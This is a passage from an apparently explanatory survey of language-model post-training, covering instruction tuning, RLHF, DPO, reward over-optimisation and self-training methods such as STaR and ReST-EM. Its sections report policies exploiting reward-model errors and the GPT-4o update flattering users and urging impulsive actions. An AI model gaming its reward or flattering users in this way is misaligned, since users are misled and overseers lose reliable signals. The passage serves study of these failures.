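| Without chain-of-thought data | 73.3 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 28.8 |
| Without reversed tasks | 73.8 | 41.7 | 41.2 | 32.2 |
| Without balancing the sources | 71.2 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 32.3 |
| Without few-shot prompts | 72.5 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 38.9 |

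A reversed task gives the model an answer and asks it to write the question. Leaving these tasks out lowered the zero-shot MMLU score by 8.6 points but did not lower scores on the practised tasks, so they helped the model with new tasks. Training with few-shot prompts also raised the zero-shot MMLU score, although Longpre and colleagues had expected few-shot and zero-shot prompts to compete, especially in a small model. They conclude that mixing the prompts helps in every setting, but in the last column the model did better on zero-shot chain-of-thought tasks without few-shot training.

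They also varied the number of training tasks, from eight to the full set. Scores on held-out tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of that number, so each doubling raised them by a similar amount. Scores on tasks used in training peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, presumably because a larger mixture leaves less training and capacity for each task. Larger models peaked later and declined less. Only the smallest of the five models did best on held-out tasks when trained on less than the full set.

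The logarithmic rule ignores differences between tasks. Longpre and colleagues warn that adding many tasks from one source can stop helping, and that using more than 1,800 tasks may bring little benefit without attention to variety and quality.

The 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 52.4 on few-shot MMLU, while OPT-IML-Max, an instruction-tuned model 58 times its size, scored 47.1. The two models differed in architecture and pre-training, so the instruction data alone can't explain the gap. When fine-tuned on a single task, Flan-T5 also learned faster than T5 and reached higher accuracy.

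### Whether fine-tuning teaches style or skill

Most of these datasets are tests with short answers, unlike what people ask an assistant to do. People preferred the answers of OpenAI's InstructGPT to those of models fine-tuned on FLAN or T0 data. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) argued that a few well-chosen examples are enough to train a good assistant from a pre-trained model. Its "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people.

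To test this, they fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and answers, and called the result LIMA. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote another 200 in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant, and adapted the last 50 from an existing collection. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset, and rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. In tests on a smaller model, filtering the examples for quality raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding more examples without more varied prompts brought little benefit.

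Some of FLAN's results fit the hypothesis. With five solved examples in the prompt, FLAN's base model scored 92.3% on SST-2, almost the same as FLAN without examples. The base model could already judge film reviews and only needed a clearer indication of the task. The URIAL method leaves the weights unchanged and uses a prompt with a few sample answers instead. *OpenScholar* (2024) quotes the conclusion of URIAL's developers that their evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews several such studies, including comparisons of the tokens that base models and chat models favour. It finds that much of the difference lies in "a narrow band of stylistic tokens".

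The same paper argues that reasoning may be less superficial. FLAN also outperformed its base model on some tasks even when the base model was given a few examples. In deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, the base model scored 58.9% with examples, and FLAN scored 72.1% without them. In the Flan-T5 experiments, chain-of-thought data raised the score on reasoning tasks from 28.8 to 35.8. This evidence is not decisive, because a better prompt might have improved the base model's results, and writing out reasoning steps is partly a matter of format.

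A weakness of the LIMA study is that it measured which answers people liked. People can prefer a travel plan for its clear, confident style, which doesn't show much about a model's ability in mathematics or programming. LIMA's safety results were also modest. The training set included 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, and the model responded safely to only 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

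The idea that fine-tuning only draws out what a model already knows still appears in textbooks. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) compares the model to a student who knows the answer but doesn't realize it until shown a few good examples. This is a reasonable account of how a model learns tone and format, but the evidence that fine-tuning adds no skill is much weaker.

### The limits of imitation

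Good answers take a lot of work to write, even if a model needs only a thousand. Zhou and colleagues call the process "laborious", and Wei and colleagues reused existing datasets because creating so many from scratch would have taken too many resources. For difficult subjects, the writers also have to be experts.

A common alternative is distillation, which trains one model on the outputs or probabilities of another. Usually a stronger model writes the answers, and the developer uses them as y in the SFT loss. Alpaca's 52,000 examples came from an OpenAI model in this way. If the developer also has the stronger model's probabilities, the weaker one can learn from all of them:

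distillation loss = − Σₜ Σᵥ qₜ(v) log Pₜ(v)

Here qₜ(v) is the probability that the stronger model gives token v at position t, and Pₜ(v) is the weaker model's. Suppose the stronger model gives "positive" 90% and "favourable" 8%. The weaker model can learn that "favourable" is also a reasonable answer, which a single written answer would not show. But distillation needs a suitable stronger model, and the weaker model can also learn its mistakes. In Self-Instruct, a model writes instruction data for its own training, so it doesn't need a stronger model.

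The loss in ordinary SFT doesn't measure how bad a wrong answer is. If the desired output is "positive" and the model gives it a probability of 60%, the loss is the same whether the other 40% is on "favourable" or on "negative". In a long answer, a wrong figure that ruins the result may add no more to the loss than a harmless change of wording. Developers can't fix this by adding bad answers to the data, because the SFT loss would train the model to write them.

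Another problem is that fine-tuning doesn't train the model to continue from its own mistakes. In a method called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, even where it would have chosen different ones. In use, it has to continue from the tokens it has written, including any mistakes. If each token independently had a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, a 200-token answer would have none only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% of the time.

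Real errors are not independent, because a model can sometimes correct an earlier mistake, but a mistake can also produce text unlike anything in the training examples and so make further mistakes more likely. Raffel and colleagues mention a related concern that models trained this way tend to write repetitive summaries, although they found T5's summaries coherent and largely correct.

A lower loss therefore does not guarantee better answers. Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity did not correlate with the quality of LIMA's answers, so they chose by hand among versions of the model saved during training, using 50 prompts kept out of the training data.

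## Human alignment through people's preferences

Judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Someone who could not summarise a legal contract may still notice that one of two summaries leaves out the penalty clause. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgements. People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The first model is then trained to produce answers that the second scores highly.

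### From backflips to summaries

Researchers first tried the method at scale on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) aimed to train behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or define with a formula, such as a backflip. A person watched two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to score behaviour in a way that predicted these choices, and the robot learned to get high scores. People judged less than 1% of what the robot did, and the backflip took about an hour of their time. The researchers kept collecting comparisons of the robot's newest behaviour, which stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the network's scores.

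At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-weight model to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large but fine-tuned only with supervised learning, the figure was 43%.

Some of this gain came from length, since the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. Among models with 6.7 billion weights, length explained about a third of the gap between the two training methods. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

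### The three steps of InstructGPT

OpenAI next extended the method from summaries to the wide range of requests its customers made. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 and used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model.

| Step | Training prompts | What the contractors supplied | Result |
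|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 | A written answer to each prompt | The SFT model |
| Reward modelling | About 33,000 | A ranking of four to nine model answers per prompt | The reward model |
| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 | Nothing | InstructGPT |

In the first step, the SFT model began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by its loss on held-out answers. But further passes kept improving both the contractors' ratings and the reward model's scores of its answers, so the researchers made 16 passes.

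In the second step, rankings gave the researchers many comparisons for little work. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The pairs from one prompt overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt at once.

### From comparisons to a score

The reward model is a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number, r, instead of token probabilities. The difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

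P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Equal scores predict a 50% preference, a gap of 1 predicts 73%, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training minimises

reward-model loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

When A scores 1 point more than B, the loss is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B. In the second case, the update narrows the gap or reverses it. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

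The reward model had 6 billion weights, even when used to train a policy with 175 billion, because a reward model of that size was less stable to train. In a test of generalisation, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so the reward models had little room to score higher.

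### The objective and its penalties

In the third step, the policy π learns to maximise

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(pre-training text)

The first average is over prompts x and the policy's own answers y. The log ratio measures how much more probable an answer has become than it was under the SFT model, and its average is the KL divergence. If an answer has become ten times as probable and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.23 points of reward, which is more than the gain from an answer that scores only 0.1 points better.

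According to Stiennon and colleagues, this penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where that model's scores are most reliable. The last term, with weight γ, rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well.

Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm, to carry out the training. In outline, it repeats these steps:

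1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the program subtracts the KL penalty.
3. Another network, the value model, estimates what score to expect. The actual score minus the expected one is the advantage. If the value model expected 0.5 and the answer earned 1.2, the advantage is 0.7.
4. The program makes the tokens in better-than-expected answers more probable and those in worse-than-expected answers less so.
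5. It stops pushing a token further once its probability has moved by a set fraction, often 20%, since the policy wrote the answer.

PPO limits the size of each update because the scores are for answers from the recent policy and become unreliable if the policy changes a lot. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the SFT model overall. PPO also needs a lot of memory, since it uses the policy, the SFT model, the reward model and the value model together. GRPO, a later algorithm for training reasoning models, does not use a value model.

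### What InstructGPT gained and lost

The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3 received a prompt with examples. On tasks such as summarization, where the model was supposed to use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

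Most of these judges had also supplied the training data. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied none, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the model had not simply learned the judges' tastes. SFT produced some of the gains but not all of them, since people preferred the final model to the 175-billion-weight SFT model in 73% of comparisons.

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections of instruction data. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79%. These collections consist mostly of tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two kinds of task made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The result therefore reflects the choice of data more than the merits of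 reinforcement learning.

InstructGPT's improvements in safety were smaller. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that instruction it did no better. When asked for toxic text, it produced more than GPT-3 did, perhaps because it was trained to follow instructions. It could also accept a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories. At other times it hedged too much, giving no prediction of what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the hedging arose because they told contractors to reward humility.

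Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The γ term, added to counter this, reduced the declines on every affected dataset and raised one score above GPT-3's, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, because it sharply reduced the reward without fully restoring the reading scores.

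Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took little computing power compared with pre-training. Pre-training GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning used 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning used 60, together less than 2% of the amount used for pre-training.

### Direct preference optimisation

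In 2023 researchers at Stanford found a way to skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RLHF objective, without the pre-training term, has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, normally the SFT model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the reference model tilted towards answers with high rewards. To see why, one can rearrange the objective, average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), into

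β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the maximum is where π equals π*.

Suppose the reference model gives two possible answers a probability of 50% each. Their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The tilt multiplies the first probability by e² ≈ 7.39 and the second by 1, which gives 3.69 and 0.5. Dividing each by their sum, 4.19, gives 88% and 12%. The penalty keeps the optimum below 100%. Always giving the better answer would score 1 − 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.65 after the penalty, while the 88% policy scores 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.72. With a β of 0.1, the probability of the better answer would rise above 99.9%.

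This formula is hard to use directly, because calculating Z(x) means adding up every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers have the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. With y_w as the preferred answer and y_l as the rejected one, the reward-model loss becomes a loss for the policy itself:

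DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), the function that turned a gap of 1 into 73%. In the example, the two log terms are 0.28 and −0.72, and the difference between them is 1, the original reward gap.

Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The updates are larger for pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, because the policy initially equals the reference model, and the weight falls to 0.27 when the gap in favor of the preferred answer reaches 1. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. Training requires only two models, the policy and the reference model, and the policy doesn't have to generate text.

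With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's beat them 57% of the time. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The largest models had only 6 billion weights, and the PPO comparison was not always strong. For dialogue, the researchers could not get an existing PPO model to do better than its base model. The experiments show that DPO is much simpler than PPO and at least competitive with it, but they are weaker evidence that DPO beats a well-tuned PPO.

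### Whose preferences

InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and most comparisons were judged by only one of them. They followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers, who also answered their questions about difficult cases. OpenAI's customers also influenced the result by supplying the prompts, and the early customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aligned the model with a specific group, not with human values in general.

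Reinforcement learning can also exaggerate a small majority. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% prefer a long one. A reward model that fits these choices scores the short answer higher by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If both answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the short one 98% of the time, so the 40% hardly ever get the answer they prefer. More comparisons would not help, because the reward model has already measured the split correctly. Ouyang and colleagues suggest training models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups, though deciding which groups to represent would still be difficult.

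### Over-optimised reward models

As Stiennon and colleagues trained a policy harder against a reward model, people liked its summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's choices. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting in *Lecture 9*, part of a course on RLHF. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the task it trained on, whereas an over-optimised policy gets better at earning the reward, even on new prompts, but the reward no longer matches what people want.

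To measure this without paying for huge numbers of human judgements, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022) used a 6-billion-weight reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons it had labelled, then trained policies to score well on the smaller models. The policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, while their gold scores rose and then fell.

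Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed simple curves. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b as constants that depend on the reward model, they are

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2 and falls back to zero when d is 4. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000.

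Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty was less useful than expected. It stopped training closer to the starting policy, much as ending the run early would, but did not raise the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that the KL penalty result may depend on their settings.

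They could not find an equally clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

This reasoning models alignment as picking the best of many random draws. The best draw improves only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Comparisons give a policy information only about the answers they include, and M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the possible gain by only about 41%. The KL budget should grow in step with log M, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

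The theory assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another. This is unrealistic, because a reward model must generalise to similar answers to be useful. The rule still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments, which used a gold model with 70 billion weights to label up to 300,000 comparisons for reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of people, so neither study accounts for how inconsistent human judges can be.

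DPO has the same problem even though it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as a substitute for the true reward and found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. A correction for length did not prevent the decline in performance and may have made it worse.

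Other remedies include averaging several reward models and collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, which Christiano and colleagues were already doing in 2017. Lambert describes a check in which Anthropic split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained the policy against the first model and scored it with both. If only the first model's score keeps rising, the policy is exploiting that model's errors. But the check cannot detect a bias present throughout the comparisons, because both reward models would learn it.

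### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

One such bias is that people tend to like answers that agree with them. A reward based on their choices can therefore teach a model to agree even when the user is wrong, a failure known as sycophancy.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In an example that Lambert quotes, a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

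The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. This was an early assessment, and the company gave no results from training runs with and without the new reward, so it isn't clear how much the buttons contributed.

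OpenAI released the update after its automatic evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and relied on the metrics. It has since promised to add such tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

A more accurate reward model would probably not have prevented this, because the users in the trial did like the answers. Comparisons record only what people approve of in the moment, which can differ from what is good for them. Developers therefore need another standard, such as accuracy checks or written rules. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had not tested the update against it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, OpenAI also conceded that a single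 default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users.

The same month, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model took second place on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. Lambert reports that Meta entered a version tuned for these voters, which gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. The version Meta released ranked far lower.

### Preference training since InstructGPT

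Developers now usually repeat the process over several rounds. Lambert says comparisons work best when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative, so developers have to replace the answers as the model changes. Meta, for example, collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Collecting this data is expensive, since even a small contract with a data company can cost about $500,000. Many teams avoid the cost by using another model as the judge, as Anthropic did in Constitutional AI, or by automatically pairing a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem.

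Preference training has also become better for a model's other abilities. In 2023 Alibaba's Qwen team reported that DPO made people like the model's answers more but lowered its benchmark scores, much as Ouyang and colleagues had found with PPO. Lambert reports that DPO improved a broad range of skills in newer open models, including Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. For Tülu 3, these skills included mathematics and programming. There can still be a trade-off. The Olmo 3 team chose to release a version that was better at mathematics, programming and reasoning over those that did best on chat tests.

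Preference training is no longer the main part of post-training. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, dates the change to DeepSeek R1 in 2025, when large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning took over that role. The talk cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing power in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pre-training shrank from 67% to 7%. Lambert attributes much of post-training's use of computing power to long tasks, some of which take hours or days, and to the models that grade the results.

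## Fine-tuning on a model's own filtered answers

In 2022, researchers began to reduce the work of writing examples for supervised fine-tuning by letting the model write its own. They kept the same loss and added a step that removes bad examples.

### Sample, filter, fine-tune, repeat

Most of these methods follow the same algorithm:

1. The current model writes one or more answers to each problem in a set.
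2. A filter discards the answers that fail some check, such as a comparison with an answer key.
3. The training program fine-tunes a model on the remaining answers.
4. The new model writes the next batch of answers, and the cycle starts again.

If the model writes four solutions to 17 times 24 that end in 408, 398, 408 and 428, the filter keeps the two that end in 408, and the model trains on their full text, including the working. Somebody still has to supply the question and the correct answer, 408. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes the training step of one such method, STaR, as the standard SFT objective applied to the solutions that pass the filter.

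Running the first three steps only once is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The repeated version resembles expert iteration, a method from 2017. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) explain in *Beyond Human Data* that expert iteration uses a search procedure to find better answers than the model would give unaided, then trains the model to imitate them. With language models, developers usually draw many samples and check them instead of using a search procedure.

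### Self-Instruct

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write the tasks as well as the answers. They started with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with an instruction and one example. To get new instructions, they showed GPT-3 eight from the pool, normally six written by people and two by GPT-3.

GPT-3 then wrote an input for each new instruction, followed by an output. In classification tasks, writing the input first skewed the data toward one label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences without any. For these tasks, the researchers had it choose the label first and then write an input to match.

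The filter let a new instruction into the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. Other rules removed tasks that mentioned images, outputs that repeated the input, and examples that had the same input but different outputs. The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples.

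No step checked whether the answers were right. One of the researchers inspected 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable. 54% of the examples had no faults.

Training on this data still raised GPT-3's overlap with the reference answers on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 on a scale of 100. An early version of InstructGPT, fine-tuned on answers that people had written, scored 40.8. The researchers also wrote 252 instructions closer to everyday use and rated both models' responses. The self-trained model gave acceptable answers about 5 percentage points less often than the early InstructGPT.

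Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 had mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should have. Much of the gain therefore probably came from learning the format of an answer, which a model can learn even from faulty examples. Improvement on the 252 instructions almost levelled off after 16,000 generated instructions. Replacing all the outputs with ones from a later InstructGPT improved the result by 10%, so better answers still helped.

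That last experiment relied on distillation, as did the Alpaca dataset. According to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), Alpaca's developers used Self-Instruct only to generate the queries. Even the original Self-Instruct completed only part of the self-evolution loop, because the researchers did not use the fine-tuned model to write another batch of data.

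### STaR and rationalisation

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added an answer key and repeated the training. It used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and datasets that had questions and answers but no reasoning. After seeing a few worked examples, GPT-J wrote a rationale, the reasoning that leads to an answer, for each question. *STaR* kept the rationales that ended in the right answer and fine-tuned GPT-J on them, and the resulting model tried the questions again. To avoid overfitting, each round started from the original GPT-J and used only the latest collection of rationales.

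This loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because a failed attempt supplies no training example. To address this, the researchers gave the model the right answer and prompted it to justify it, a method they called rationalisation. For a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, for example, the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct. The model might write that the answer must be a place that holds groceries before payment. The program then removes the hint from the training example, so the model learns as if it had found the answer unaided.

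| Method | CommonsenseQA, % correct | GSM8K, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J prompted with worked examples | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalisation | 72.5 | 10.7 |

CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K contains grade-school word problems. On CommonsenseQA, a model trained with STaR nearly matched a GPT-3 model about 30 times its size, which scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. Rationalisation hardly helped on GSM8K, where it supplied only 0.5% of the training problems. It helped more with arithmetic, where accuracy on two-digit addition rose from below 1% to 32% after one round. Without rationalisation, the model generally had to learn shorter sums before it made progress on longer ones.

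The filter checks only the final answer, so it can let bad reasoning through. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions and guesses on the rest. Lucky guesses then make up 23% of the answers the filter keeps if each question has five options, and 43% if it has two. Zelikman and colleagues found rationales that only claimed the chosen option had the property in the question. When they sampled more varied rationales, such cases became more common and the trained models performed worse.

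Rationalisation carries a similar risk, since the model can work towards an answer it already has. Singh and colleagues left it out after early tests produced many more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning. The method also needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on arithmetic.

### ReST and expectation-maximisation

In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) proposed an alternative to the usual form of RLHF that takes less compute. The policy generates a large batch of answers, and training reuses that batch for several updates. As Singh and colleagues describe it, each successive update keeps only answers above a higher reward threshold, for example 0.5 and then 0.7.

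Singh and colleagues simplified this into ReST-EM for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, so one threshold is enough. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between two steps. In ReST-EM, the expectation step works out the distribution of the model's correct answers, and the maximisation step fits the model to that distribution.

A short derivation shows why this should raise the expected reward. For one problem, let p(y) be the probability that the current model writes answer y, and let r(y) be 1 if y is correct and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then the success rate:

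s = Σ p(y) r(y)

Discarding the wrong answers leaves the distribution

q(y) = p(y) r(y) / s

If the model writes one correct solution 15% of the time and another 5% of the time, s is 20%, and the two make up 75% and 25% of the filtered data. Fine-tuning on this data produces a new model p′ with success rate s′. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a rule known as Jensen's inequality, so

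log s′ ≥ Σ q(y) log( p′(y) / q(y) )

For the old model, p(y) / q(y) equals s for every correct answer, so the same expression comes to exactly log s. Subtracting gives

log s′ − log s ≥ Σ q(y) [ log p′(y) − log p(y) ]

The right-hand side is how much fine-tuning lowers the SFT loss on the correct answers, so any reduction guarantees a higher success rate. If the loss falls by 0.1, the success rate grows by a factor of at least e^0.1 ≈ 1.105, for example from 20% to at least 22.1%.

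This guarantee applies only to the training problem, and it assumes that the samples represent all the model's correct answers. With only a few samples, the model can lower its loss by memorising them. The guarantee also covers only what the filter measures, so a lucky guess counts as a success.

ReST-EM is close to ordinary reinforcement learning. Zelikman and colleagues note that when the reward is 1 or 0, wrong answers contribute nothing to the gradient of the expected reward, which has the same effect as filtering them out. The main difference is that ReST-EM draws one large batch of samples from the model per round, while standard reinforcement learning keeps drawing new ones as the policy changes.

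### Gains and overfitting

Singh and colleagues tested ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH training set and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. The models wrote 32 solutions to each MATH problem and 64 to each APPS problem. The researchers checked the mathematics against an answer key and the programs with test cases.

| Task | Smaller model's gain | Larger model's gain | Effect of further rounds |
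|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5.94 points (PaLM 2-S) | 6.34 points (PaLM 2-L) | Small further gains |
| APPS | 5.6 points (PaLM 2-S*) | 6.4 points (PaLM 2-L) | Lower test scores from round 2 |

On MATH, PaLM 2-L solved 41% of the test problems after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached only 40.3%, so having the improved model write new solutions helped. On APPS, the model began to overfit in the second round, when its test scores fell while its scores on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training problems.

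Like STaR, ReST-EM fine-tunes the original model in every round, while ReST continues from the previous round's model. In a direct comparison, the two approaches did about equally well on APPS, but restarting from the original model gave much better results on HumanEval, a programming test the models had not trained on.

PaLM 2-L also improved more when trained on its own solutions than on human ones. The researchers compared the two using one solution to each of about 5,000 MATH questions. They suggest that the model's own solutions were closer to what it would naturally write. But the smaller PaLM 2-S improved more with the larger model's solutions than with its own, perhaps because the larger model had solved more of the questions.

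### The shortage of hard examples

A filter that keeps correct answers fills the training set with easy problems. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, ten samples include at least one correct answer about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so the problem usually appears in the data, but with few examples. The last column of the table shows the effect of the settings Singh and colleagues used for MATH, which were 32 samples and a limit of ten correct solutions per problem.

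| Success rate | Correct answers in 10 samples, on average | Chance of at least one in 10 | Solutions kept from 32 samples, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | Over 99.9% | 10 |
| 20% | 2 | 89% | About 6 |
| 2% | 0.2 | 18% | About 0.6 |

Without the limit, 32 samples per problem would yield about 26 examples of the easiest problem and six of the middle one. The limit reduces that imbalance but can't create solutions to the hardest problem, for which all 32 samples are wrong about half the time. Drawing more samples would help but take more compute. With 100 samples, a problem with a 2% success rate yields at least one correct answer 87% of the time.

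ReST-EM helped at every level of difficulty, but it helped most on questions that the original model had answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time. The model had little room to improve on easier questions, and it produced few correct answers to learn from on harder ones. Some self-play methods balance the data by generating problems of suitable difficulty.

### Majority votes in place of an answer key

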